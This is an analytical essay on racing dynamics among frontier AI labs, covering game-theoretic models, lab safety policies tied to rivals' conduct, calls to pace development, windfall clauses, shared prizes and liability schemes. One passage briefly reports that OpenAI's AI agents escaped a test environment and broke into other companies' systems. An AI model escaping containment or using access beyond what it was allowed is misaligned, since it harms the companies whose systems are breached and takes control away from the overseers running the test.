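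Hill and Stein think rushing is most likely to lower quality where steady work improves the result. Rushing might do less harm in a field that depends on sudden breakthroughs. They also expect important projects to attract the most competition where scientists agree on which problems matter, as they do in structural biology.

### Who pays for the rushed work?

Much of the harm from rushing falls on other people. A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug usually requires a more precise one. About 35 percent of the structures from universities and companies fell short of a proposed standard for that purpose. The team that rushed has little reason to consider this harm, just as a lab ignores the hazard externality.

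Later teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. On average, the best version of a structure appeared 4.1 years after the first. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which later structures were attempts to correct a rushed one and how much each cost.

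The team that published first kept its credit even when its structure was poor. These results therefore can't show whether scientists would slow down if one team's carelessness could destroy everyone's reward. A second team could also repair the damage by redoing the structure for about $120,000.

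## Does competition among frontier AI labs fit the models?

Structural biologists rushed their work even though a team that came second still got most of the reward for coming first. A frontier lab may lose far more by coming second, but that depends on how the rewards in the AI market are split. So far, no single company has taken them all.

### Is the prize winner-take-all?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but lost the lead in less than four years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay critical of the industry, judged that Anthropic was winning the AI race by September 2026. Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. OpenAI remained one of the leading labs after losing first place, so the market is a tournament but not, at present, a winner-take-all contest.

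One change of leader is weak evidence about how much a lead helps. In Gan's two scenarios, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5 or by about 1.12. The trailing lab would still win 29 percent of the time in the first scenario and 47 percent in the second. Reliably distinguishing the two scenarios would take around 40 contests, and frontier labs have had far fewer.

Labs compete for what they expect to earn later, so their present income is also a poor guide to the size of the prize. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That figure covers all the spending a company could conceivably compete for, rather than the sales it expects, but it suggests how large a prize investors were hearing about.

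Suppose two labs each earn 10 a year from similar products, and there is a 5 percent chance that a breakthrough will bring 1,000 to whichever lab makes it first. That chance adds 50 to the expected prize gap, five times what either lab earns in a year, but the labs' equal market shares don't reflect it.

Cheap alternatives make a lead less valuable. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, describing a "long tail of small custom models" spreading through businesses. A business that can adapt a small model to its needs will pay less for the best one. Models that anyone can download have the same effect once they match the leader's model. If a lead earns 10 a month until a free equivalent arrives, it is worth 120 if that takes a year and 30 if it takes three months.

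Fast followers reduce the reward for leading, but a lab with a short lead can still have a reason to hurry. If the free model will arrive on a fixed date, each month of extra testing reduces the lab's reward by 10, whether its lead would be a year or three months. That loss is a twelfth of the total reward in the first case and a third in the second.

### Would the first lab gain a decisive advantage?

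The prize would be much closer to winner-take-all if the first lab to build a very capable system could stay ahead for good. The main argument for such a lasting lead is that AI now helps to build better AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

Faster progress makes a given head start matter more. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another on the same path. If capability doubles every year, the leader's models are about 19 percent more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every month, they are eight times as capable.

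The follower still reaches each level three months later. The lead is decisive only if the leader uses those months to do something the follower can't undo. For example, a company might sign most customers to long contracts, or a state might disable its rival's AI programme.

People who argue against slowing down often assume that one country can gain this kind of advantage over another. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a pause by the United States alone would give China "an enormous advantage". Amodei also believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

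Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the assumption that winning brings a decisive advantage. Roussel and colleagues cite this challenge and allow for it in their model. A loser might share in the benefits of the winner's AI, and a technical lead might turn into military power too slowly to be decisive. The model therefore lets the winner's advantage range from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes all.

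The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states, again assuming a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. It shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before a state does better by pausing.

| Winner's advantage | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

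Halving the winner's advantage lowers the first threshold by about four fifths and the second by more than half. Here the loser gains and the winner gives up nothing, so the effect isn't quite the same as that of dividing a fixed prize more evenly.

A company has fewer ways than a state to stop a rival permanently. It can't legally attack the rival's data centres, and a government may step in if the company grows too powerful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, describes competition as a protection against concentrated power. But competition can protect people only if it continues after much more capable AI arrives, and whether it would is the point in dispute.

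### Do labs tie their safety to their rivals' conduct?

Two leading labs have written that their safety measures may depend on what others do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Under the clause's conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

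The check on overall risk resembles Tan's argument that a danger the rival has already created does not affect a lab's decision. The check works if a second dangerous system adds little risk to the first. But if each system could cause a catastrophe independently, a lab that asked only whether the world was already dangerous would miss the danger its own system adds.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".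 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some planned protections might have been impossible for any company acting alone. The announcement cites a RAND report which found that the strictest standard for protecting models from theft was not yet achievable.

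The July 2026 version of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in different competitive positions once a model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Anthropic's position | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
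| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong protections | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed to do so |
| Rivals are close, and some have weak protections | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

These commitments follow the models closely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a team that is far enough ahead chooses full safety, and safety falls as the lead narrows. Being careful when rivals are careful is the safe equilibrium of a stag hunt. The last row is the dangerous case, where the policy leaves Anthropic free to race. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so the policy shows only what the company is prepared to do.

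A lab can make its safety commitments depend on what rivals do without starting a race. In the two-lab game with a 30 percent chance that a fast lab causes a catastrophe, suppose one lab promises to be careful but to speed up as soon as it sees the other doing so. The other lab's expected payoff is 50 if it stays careful. If it speeds up, its expected payoff is 35 if the first lab notices in time and 56 if it doesn't. The other lab therefore does better by staying careful if the chance of being noticed in time is above about 29 percent.

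Labs may not be able to see that much of each other's safety work. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. OpenAI's clause is also a weak threat, because OpenAI promises to limit how far it would loosen its safeguards. Those limits protect the public, but they also give a careless rival less reason to change.

There is also a case for an unconditional promise. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety, its competitors should slow down too. If real labs respond that way, Anthropic gave up a way to slow its rivals. Anthropic assumes that they would continue regardless.

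The record does not clearly support either side. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own first framework. But a framework is easy to write, and rivals that copy one may not copy an expensive pause.

### Would labs slow down if the others did?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They wanted the ability to slow down but didn't promise to use it. OpenAI was similarly cautious, saying in its own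 statement that it expects the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The companies' leaders went further in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for slower progress, the four biggest labs all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei committed Anthropic alone to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but limits on the pace of progress were to depend on coordination between companies and then between governments.

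In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes writing such limits into law. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead.

A lab would have reason to call for a law binding all labs in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but it would keep an unenforced agreement only in a stag hunt. Support for such a law therefore can't show whether a lab would hold back if its rivals merely said they would.

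Restraint is better evidence when it sets a lab back. Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run and waits 14 days before using new models for research, which goes beyond what the simplest prisoner's dilemma predicts. But these measures may set it back very little. Research continues during the six-week training delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

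Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks the 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The waits would total only 84 days, even over the six further generations of models he supposes.

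Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices.

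Amodei admits that the same lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad tradeoff if even the best lab's practices aren't safe enough, especially since a lab in second place can also set an example. He adds that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

Sacks attributes the call for regulation to a different motive, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that a company shapes the rules to keep its competitors out. He argues that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with a law costs 50 million dollars, a lab with 10 billion in revenue spends half a percent of it, while a start-up with 100 million spends half.

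How strong this objection is depends on whom the rules cover. Amodei proposes rules for frontier companies, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Exempting smaller developers would weaken the charge of regulatory capture but leave another danger, because users can strip the safeguards from small models they download.

Karpf also suspects that the company asking everyone to slow down is the one in front. That company would benefit from a rule that froze the order of the labs. This can't fully explain September's endorsements, because labs that were behind joined in. However, a lab that is behind gives up nothing by endorsing a law that doesn't exist yet.

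A lab can also want common rules out of self-interest without trying to exclude rivals. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. The details of a proposal could help distinguish these motives. A lab trying to exclude small rivals should prefer costly paperwork for everyone, while a lab trying to relieve competitive pressure should accept limits that bind only the largest developers, including itself.

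### Do labs follow different research paths?

Cabral's model predicts that a laggard will sometimes choose a less promising path because the leader isn't on it. Dasgupta and Maskin instead expect competitors' projects to be too similar. At the broadest level, frontier labs seem to fit the second prediction better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build large general-purpose language models, and Amodei says labs across the industry are using AI to improve AI.

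This doesn't refute Cabral. In his model, both firms take the same path if it is much better than the others, and labs may believe this about language models. His result applies to two firms with a clear gap between them, whereas several frontier labs are close together and have traded places. Labs on the same broad path may also be making different bets on data or training methods, which they mostly keep secret.

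A better test would follow individual labs over time. If the theory is right, a lab that falls behind should move researchers and computing power towards methods its rivals aren't using, and move them back after it catches up. A lab that had always preferred unusual methods would keep using them whatever its rank. Nobody outside the labs can see their staffing and computing budgets in enough detail to check.

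### Why haste doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose a lab cuts its safety testing from 30 days to 10. It may fear losing the prize, but it would make the same cut if its leaders thought the model was harmless, if they were too optimistic about their safeguards, or if investors wanted revenue this quarter. A researcher who knows only that testing was shortened can't tell which of these reasons explains the cut.

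These explanations predict different reactions to events.

| Event | If the prize drives haste | If another cause does |
|---|---|---|
| A rival unexpectedly releases a strong model | Testing gets shorter | With low estimates of danger, testing was already short and doesn't change |
| The lab's lead grows | Testing gets longer | With optimism about safeguards, no change |
| The lab sells shares to the public | No change | With investor pressure, testing gets shorter |
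| New evidence of danger appears | Little change if rivals carry on | With low estimates of danger, testing gets longer |

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of how long a lab tests its models before and after a rival's release. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Competition grew over those years, but OpenAI also gained experience, and its updated framework relies partly on automated tests. Faster tests can be just as thorough, so a researcher would need to know what the testers checked as well as how long they took.

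The timing of the rival's release also matters, because labs may all speed up together when a new method becomes available. The best cases would be releases that surprised the other labs, whose earlier testing plans could then serve as a comparison. Even then, a rival's safe launch might persuade a lab that its own similar system was safe, as in Choi and colleagues' model, and the lab would have a good reason to test less.

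Evidence on investors is limited. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after it announced the waiting period and the training delay. Shareholders evidently weren't alarmed, but they may have thought the delays too short to matter or expected a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Comparing Anthropic's testing before and after it went public would be more informative, provided that competition didn't change much at the same time.

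Estimates of danger have some effect. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman, its chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused even though its rivals hadn't, which doesn't fit a version of Tan's argument in which fear of disaster never slows a lab. However, OpenAI may have had to pause simply to repair its security.

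Low estimates of danger also can't explain the behaviour of everyone at these companies. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones, according to VandeHei and Allen. But those employees may not set the schedule. Private forecasts that executives wrote down before deciding on a release would be better evidence than staff opinion or public warnings.

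Anthropic's training delay, due to last from November 2026 to January 2027, offers a partial test. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect rivals to take more care while it lasts. Rivals should carry on as before if they are in a prisoner's dilemma or if they never thought the danger was serious, so unchanged behavior wouldn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI published its own call for limits on the day Anthropic announced the delay, so a slowdown at OpenAI might be a response to Anthropic, or both companies might be reacting to the same worrying results.

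## Would sharing the prize reduce risk-taking?

Sharing the prize can slow a lab down only if the lab is hurrying to win it. It would not change the behaviour of leaders who think their models are harmless. For labs that are hurrying to win the prize, the effect of sharing it depends on who receives the money and whether a catastrophe would destroy that money.

### Paying the loser

In the earlier game between two labs, the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and a fast lab beats a careful one four times in five. If a fast lab wins, there is a probability p that it causes a catastrophe, which leaves both labs with nothing. Suppose the loser instead gets 50 unless there is a catastrophe.

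Two careful labs then expect 75 each. A lab that speeds up against a careful rival wins four times in five, and collects the 100 if it avoids a catastrophe. The fifth time, its careful rival wins safely and it gets 50. Speeding up therefore pays when

80(1 − p) + 10 > 75

which means p must be below 18.75 percent, half the previous limit of 37.5 percent.

If both labs are fast, each expects 75(1 − p). A lab that slows down wins 100 safely one time in five. Otherwise it gets 50, provided that its fast rival doesn't cause a catastrophe. It does better by staying fast when

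75(1 − p) > 20 + 40(1 − p)

This holds while p is below about 43 percent, down from 60 percent.

More generally, let the loser get a fraction ℓ of the winner's prize, and let q be the chance that a fast lab beats a careful one. The two limits on p are then

(1 − ℓ)(q − ½)/q and 1 − (1 − q)/[½ − ℓ(q − ½)]

| Loser's prize, if the winner gets 100 | Speeding up against a careful rival pays if p is below | Staying fast against a fast rival pays if p is below |
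|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 25 | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| 50 | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| 75 | 9.4% | 27.3% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

Adding 50 for the loser raises the total reward to 150, but dividing the original 100 into 67 and 33 would make the labs just as safe. The limits are the same in both cases because they depend only on the ratio between the two prizes.

The labs may still race even if the loser gets a prize of 50. If p is 30 percent, each lab in the winner-take-all game goes fast whatever its rival does. When the loser gets 50, each lab does better by matching its rival's choice to be careful or go fast. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the labs still have to trust each other to be careful. The loser must get more than about 71 before being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

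For sharing to reduce risk-taking, the loser's prize must also be something a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose each lab's owners have already taken out 50 in cash, which they keep whatever happens, and the winner gets 50 more. The winner still ends up with 100 and the loser with 50, but the limits go back to 37.5 and 60 percent. Owners who sell most of their shares before the race ends would be in a similar position.

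Cross-ownership is one way to give the losing lab part of the prize. Suppose each lab's shareholders swapped a third of their shares for a third of the other lab's. The winning lab's original shareholders would then keep two-thirds of the prize, and the losing lab's would receive the other third. Competition authorities might object, since companies that share profits have less reason to compete on price. A guaranteed share for losers could also attract new labs into the race.

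### Giving the money to outsiders

A **windfall clause** is a promise by an AI company to donate much of any extremely large profits it makes. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it mainly as a way to spread the benefits of advanced AI.

In the two-lab game, a windfall clause has no effect on labs that care only about their own money. If the winner has to give half of its 100 to charity, it keeps 50 and the loser still gets nothing. The limits stay at 37.5 and 60 percent, because the clause reduces what a lab can lose in a catastrophe as much as what it can win.

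The clause does reduce risk-taking if a lab would lose more than its prize in a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe also does other damage worth 100 to each lab. A lab facing a careful rival then gains from speeding up if p is below 18.75 percent when the winner keeps 100, but only if p is below 12.5 percent when the winner keeps 50.

It can also help if labs value what the donations achieve. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The winner donates a fraction t of its prize. Every team rates the donations on a scale d, where 0 means they are as good as keeping the money and 1 means they are as bad as a disaster. If e is a team's enmity towards its rivals, the clause changes it to

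e(1 − t)/(1 − td)

A donation is worth the same to a team no matter which team makes it, so the teams compete only for the share that the winner keeps, which is the 1 − t in the formula. The denominator is the value of a safe win after the donation.

For example, suppose that e is 0.5 and everyone knows that the strongest team leads by 0.25. Without a clause, that team chooses a safety level of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. The table shows what happens if the winner has to donate half of its prize.

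| How teams see the donations | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | 50% | 0.50 |
| Good (d = 0.2) | 10% | 0.81 |
| Fair (d = 0.5) | 25% | 0.56 |
| Nearly as bad as disaster (d = 0.9) | 45% | 0.30 |

In the second row, the leader gives away half of its prize and is still better off, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. In the last row, the donation is worth so little to the teams that safety barely improves, and the leader would refuse to sign. A leader whose lead is more than 0.5 would also refuse, because it is already fully safe and would gain nothing by donating.

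Teams that sign before they know who is ahead have more to gain when the race is more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, each team would gain from pledging the entire prize if d is below about 0.42. With five teams, d can be as high as 0.67, so the teams would accept the clause even if they liked the donations less than a rival's victory.

### Who would sign, and would the winner pay?

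If a safe race benefits everyone, each lab would like the others to sign a windfall clause while it keeps its own profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* proposes that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. A lab then can't benefit from the others signing unless it signs too, so it should sign if it prefers a clause that binds everyone to no clause. But under this rule any single lab can block the clause, including a foreign lab that rejects it for political reasons.

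O'Keefe and colleagues also considered whether the winner would keep its promise, since a company with enormous profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause works only if labs believe during the race that the winner will pay afterwards. If they expect it not to, they will ignore the clause when they decide how much safety to give up.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* is more optimistic that labs would want to stay in the agreement during the race. Learning who is ahead often makes a clause more attractive to them, because a close race is dangerous. The exception is a lab with a comfortable lead. In the paper's model such a lab is safe anyway, so its leaving would do little damage, but a real lab might be wrong about how safe it is.

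The nearest real example is much smaller. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic will commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve, and might add more as the company grows. If every lab gave away 5 percent, and d were 0.2, the chance of disaster in the example above would fall only from 50 to about 48 percent.

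Anthropic's pledge doesn't bind its rivals, though it might slightly reduce their fear of losing to Anthropic if they like what the fund supports. That is hard to judge, because Pollard and Grantham-Philips found that Anthropic hadn't settled who would choose the beneficiaries. Neither had OpenAI, which is also discussing ways to share its wealth. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while public reactions to AI were becoming more negative. Concern for its reputation may therefore have motivated the pledge more than any wish to slow the race.

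### Publishing every finding

Labs could share their research instead of their profits. Gan considers a case where every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so hurrying would not improve any lab's chance of winning the prize.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When three labs work separately, one that delays by a month waits the whole month for its income but removes only a third of the hazard. If they publish everything, all three advance together, and each contributes a third of their progress. A lab that does less research then delays everyone, itself included, by a third as much as if all three had cut back. Its wait for income and the reduction in hazard are both a third as large, so it makes the same choice that a common rule would require.

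In Gan's main scenario, publication therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe as far as a common rule would, from 75 to 6 percent.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication would achieve less.

- **Delays:** A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. With Gan's numbers, a three-month lead multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by about 1.25.
- **Private research:** A lab can publish most of its findings and keep the best ones. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since they would have to know what the lab had found.
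- **Foreign rivals:** Published findings reach labs in other countries, which may use them to go faster without publishing anything in return.

The third problem is hard to fix. Sharing findings only among domestic labs would keep them from foreign rivals, but thousands of employees at competing companies would have to keep the same secrets.

Gan's model also leaves out misuse. It treats catastrophe as labs failing to control their own systems, but published methods could also help criminals or hostile governments build AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Once others have copied a method, the lab that published it can't withdraw it the way it could withdraw a dangerous product.

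Misuse would have to be very likely to cancel out the benefit of ideal publication. In Gan's less dangerous scenario, a race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which full publication would cut to 3.8 percent. Publication would still lower the overall risk unless it added more than a 22 percent chance of an equally bad disaster through misuse. But if the labs kept racing in private or foreign labs used the findings to speed up, the benefit would be smaller and a much lower risk of misuse could outweigh it. Publishing safety findings avoids much of this problem, though it doesn't stop the labs from competing on capability.

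### Rewarding moderate results

A prize's design can also discourage gambles that harm only the gambler. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the most moderate result, for example by announcing a target and rewarding whoever comes closest to it.

In the earlier example, two equal players can each choose a spread of 1 or 4. When the higher result wins, both choose 4 and their effort falls to 0.25. If the result closest to 2 wins instead, a player with a wide spread will often land far from the target. When both players have a spread of 1 and one secretly switches to 4, that player's chance of winning falls from 50 to about 23 percent, so both choose 1.

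The target also restores most of their effort. Their effort now satisfies

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0) × (A − B)

where A is the chance that the average of their two results is below the target, and B is the chance that it is above. Working harder helps a player who would otherwise fall short and hurts one who would otherwise overshoot. With a target of 2, the players usually fall short, and each chooses an effort of 0.89. That is close to the 1 they would choose in an ordinary contest with a spread of 1.

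This depends on setting the right target. If the target is 0.5, effort falls to 0.26 because the players fear overshooting. If it is 20, the closest result is almost always the highest one, so the players go back to gambling.

An AI market could hardly run such a scheme. Nobody knows in advance how good next year's best model should be, and customers won't pay extra for a model because it is closer to average. A lab that overshot the target could also release a deliberately weakened model and keep the better one for itself. Hvide suggests that the idea may help explain workplace norms that promote mediocrity, which would be a drawback in a field where most of the benefit comes from exceptional results.

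### Adding a second prize

A second prize is easier to run because organisers only need to rank the results. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) models contestants who start with equal stakes and gamble in private. Each can stop at any time and must stop if it goes bankrupt. The organiser then ranks them by how much they have left.

The table applies their formulas to three contestants who each start with 100 points. In the unfavourable case, a contestant loses an average of half a point every 100 rounds, while luck typically moves the total about 10 points up or down.

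| Odds | Prizes | Best result, on average | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Winner takes all | 180 | 100 |
| Fair | First and second share equally | 135 | 100 |
| Unfavourable | Winner takes all | 134 | 84 |
| Unfavourable | First and second share equally | 119 | 95 |

When the odds are unfavourable, contestants gamble for about 3,300 rounds on average if the winner takes all, compared with 1,000 if the top two share the prize. More equal prizes always shorten the gambling in this model. They improve the average result if gambling loses points on average, and worsen it if gambling gains points.

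However, Nutz and Zhang prove that winner-take-all always produces the highest expected best result, even when the odds are unfavourable. An organiser who needs only one good design should therefore give the whole prize to the winner, but spreading the money widely is better if the goal is to improve the typical contestant's result. With ten contestants and fair odds, for example, the fifth-best result is highest when the top seven receive equal prizes.

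The best prize scheme is different when contestants choose between research methods and the organiser wants an answer quickly. Suzuki (2010), in *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes*, gives the example of the race to sequence human DNA. The US National Institutes of Health used a well-known method, while the company Celera tried a new one. In Suzuki's model, two competitors each choose between a safe method that takes a known amount of time and a risky one that may be much faster or much slower. If the risky method usually takes a long time, a winner-take-all prize makes too many competitors choose it.

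Suppose the safe method would take each of two labs between 10 and 20 months, with every duration equally likely, and each lab knows only its own duration. The risky method takes 5 months one time in five and 60 months otherwise. If the first lab to finish gets a prize of 100, the 40 percent of labs with the slowest safe methods gamble on the risky one, because they would probably lose otherwise. The first solution then arrives after 16.2 months on average. If only the slowest 7.5 percent gambled, it would arrive after 13.2 months on average, because it would be rare for both labs to gamble and fail.

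The organiser can do this by paying about 85 to the winner and 15 to the loser, but only if the loser finishes within two years. A lab that uses the safe method is then sure to get at least 15, while one that gambles and fails usually gets nothing. Without the time limit, the loser's prize would reward a failed gamble too. In Suzuki's model, competitors value late payments less, which has a similar effect to the time limit.

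Alternatively, the organiser could choose between two payment rules by lottery after the competitors have chosen their methods. One rule gives everything to the winner, and the other pays each competitor for its own speed regardless of rank. If the organiser cares only about avoiding the longest possible delay, hiring one lab may be better than holding a winner-take-all contest. In the example, a single lab using the safe method would finish within 20 months, while two competitors might take 60 months.

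Suzuki notes that the case for a second prize is unclear if no safe method exists. "Safe" here means only that the lab knows roughly when it will finish, so scaling up a familiar training method might count as safe for AI. A second prize could therefore encourage labs to use a reliable method to build a dangerous model sooner.

### What a flatter prize costs

Splitting the prize more evenly gives competitors less reason to work, as in Lazear and Rosen's model. Suzuki finds a similar effect when competitors can earn money from other work. If they share the prize equally no matter who solves the problem, each may do its other work and wait for its rival to solve it. A deadline can restore their effort, but only if neglecting the problem would slow them down a lot and the other work pays little.

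Sharing the prize can also increase effort. Nutz and Zhang cite a related model in which contestants work harder when prizes are flatter, because more unequal prizes discourage them. If dividing the AI market more evenly encouraged lagging labs to spend more on capability research, it could speed up the race.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the delay when a flatter prize does slow the labs. Halving the contested part of the reward lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, but lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 29. Patients who need a medicine that only more advanced AI could discover would wait up to 11 months longer for it. That delay seems small compared with such a large fall in risk, but someone who thought the risk was close to zero would see almost no benefit in accepting it.

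## Would liability, common limits or fewer labs reduce it?

Sharing the prize lowers what a lab gains by hurrying. Governments could instead make labs pay for the disasters they cause, limit how fast every lab may go, or reduce the number of labs in the race.

### Making labs pay for disasters

Suppose that in the race between two labs, a lab that causes a catastrophe loses its prize and also has to pay damages. As before, the winner gets 100, a fast lab beats a careful one four times in five, and a fast winner causes a catastrophe with probability p.

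| Damages | Speeding up against a careful rival pays if p is below | Staying fast against a fast rival pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 18.8% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 5.5% |

Damages can deter a lab from moving fast more than an equally large loss that falls on both labs. If a catastrophe cost each lab an extra 1,000, a lab with a fast rival would stay fast until p reached 12 percent, because slowing down wouldn't protect it from its rival's mistakes. With damages of 1,000 instead, it would stay fast only until p reached 5.5 percent, because a careful lab never has to pay them.

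Tan uses this difference to work out how large the damages should be. In Tan's model, the loss D from a catastrophe cancels out because a lab suffers it whether it deploys first or its rival does. Damages L don't cancel out, since only the lab that deploys first can owe them. If the prize is V, the chance of a safe result is π and deployment costs I, a lab gains by going first when

πV > I + (1 − π)L

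The two labs gain jointly only when

πV > I + 2(1 − π)D

The conditions are the same when L = 2D, so damages should be twice one lab's loss. In the earlier example, deployment cost 10, the chance of a safe result was 80 percent, and D was 1,000. Damages of 2,000 raise the smallest prize worth racing for from 12.5 to 512.5, which is also the smallest prize that makes deployment worthwhile for the two labs together.

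Smaller damages still help, because each extra 100 in damages raises the smallest worthwhile prize by 25. Damages of 350 are enough to deter a lab competing for a prize of 100, and damages of 1,000 would be enough to eliminate the suicide region, in which labs deploy at an expected loss.

Tan's rule assumes that the rival will deploy if the lab doesn't. If the rival would wait, the lab already counts its own loss of 1,000, and damages of 1,000 are enough to make it count its rival's loss too. Damages of 2,000 would then make the lab more cautious than is best for the two labs together. Neither figure includes harm to the public, which a court would have to add.

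Liability has a similar effect in Gan's model, where each of three labs expects an income of 200. If a lab that caused a catastrophe had to pay its two rivals the 400 they had lost, it would take into account all the risk it creates, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to roughly 33 percent. But the catastrophe would also destroy the income from which the lab would have to pay.

### When a lab can't pay

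A lab can't pay more in damages than it owns. If the lab in Tan's example has assets of 200, damages of 2,000 deter it no more than damages of 200 would, and it will race for any prize above 62.5. Nor could any court award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Tan accepts that no company could cover twice the cost of global ruin, and proposes that a lab put money into a catastrophe bond or an account controlled by an independent custodian before deploying. The lab would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

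A deposit that a lab is certain to lose if it deploys first can be smaller than damages it pays only after a disaster, and still deter it equally well. With a prize of 100, the lab in the example gains 70 by deploying first, so losing a deposit of 70 would cancel the gain. Disaster happens one time in five, so damages would have to be 350 to have the same effect. A deposit would have to be 400 to match damages of 2,000.

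The deposit gives a lab a reason to get a certificate, but this makes the public safer only if unsafe systems fail the test. Tan also warns that a lab expecting total dominance might be willing to forfeit the deposit.

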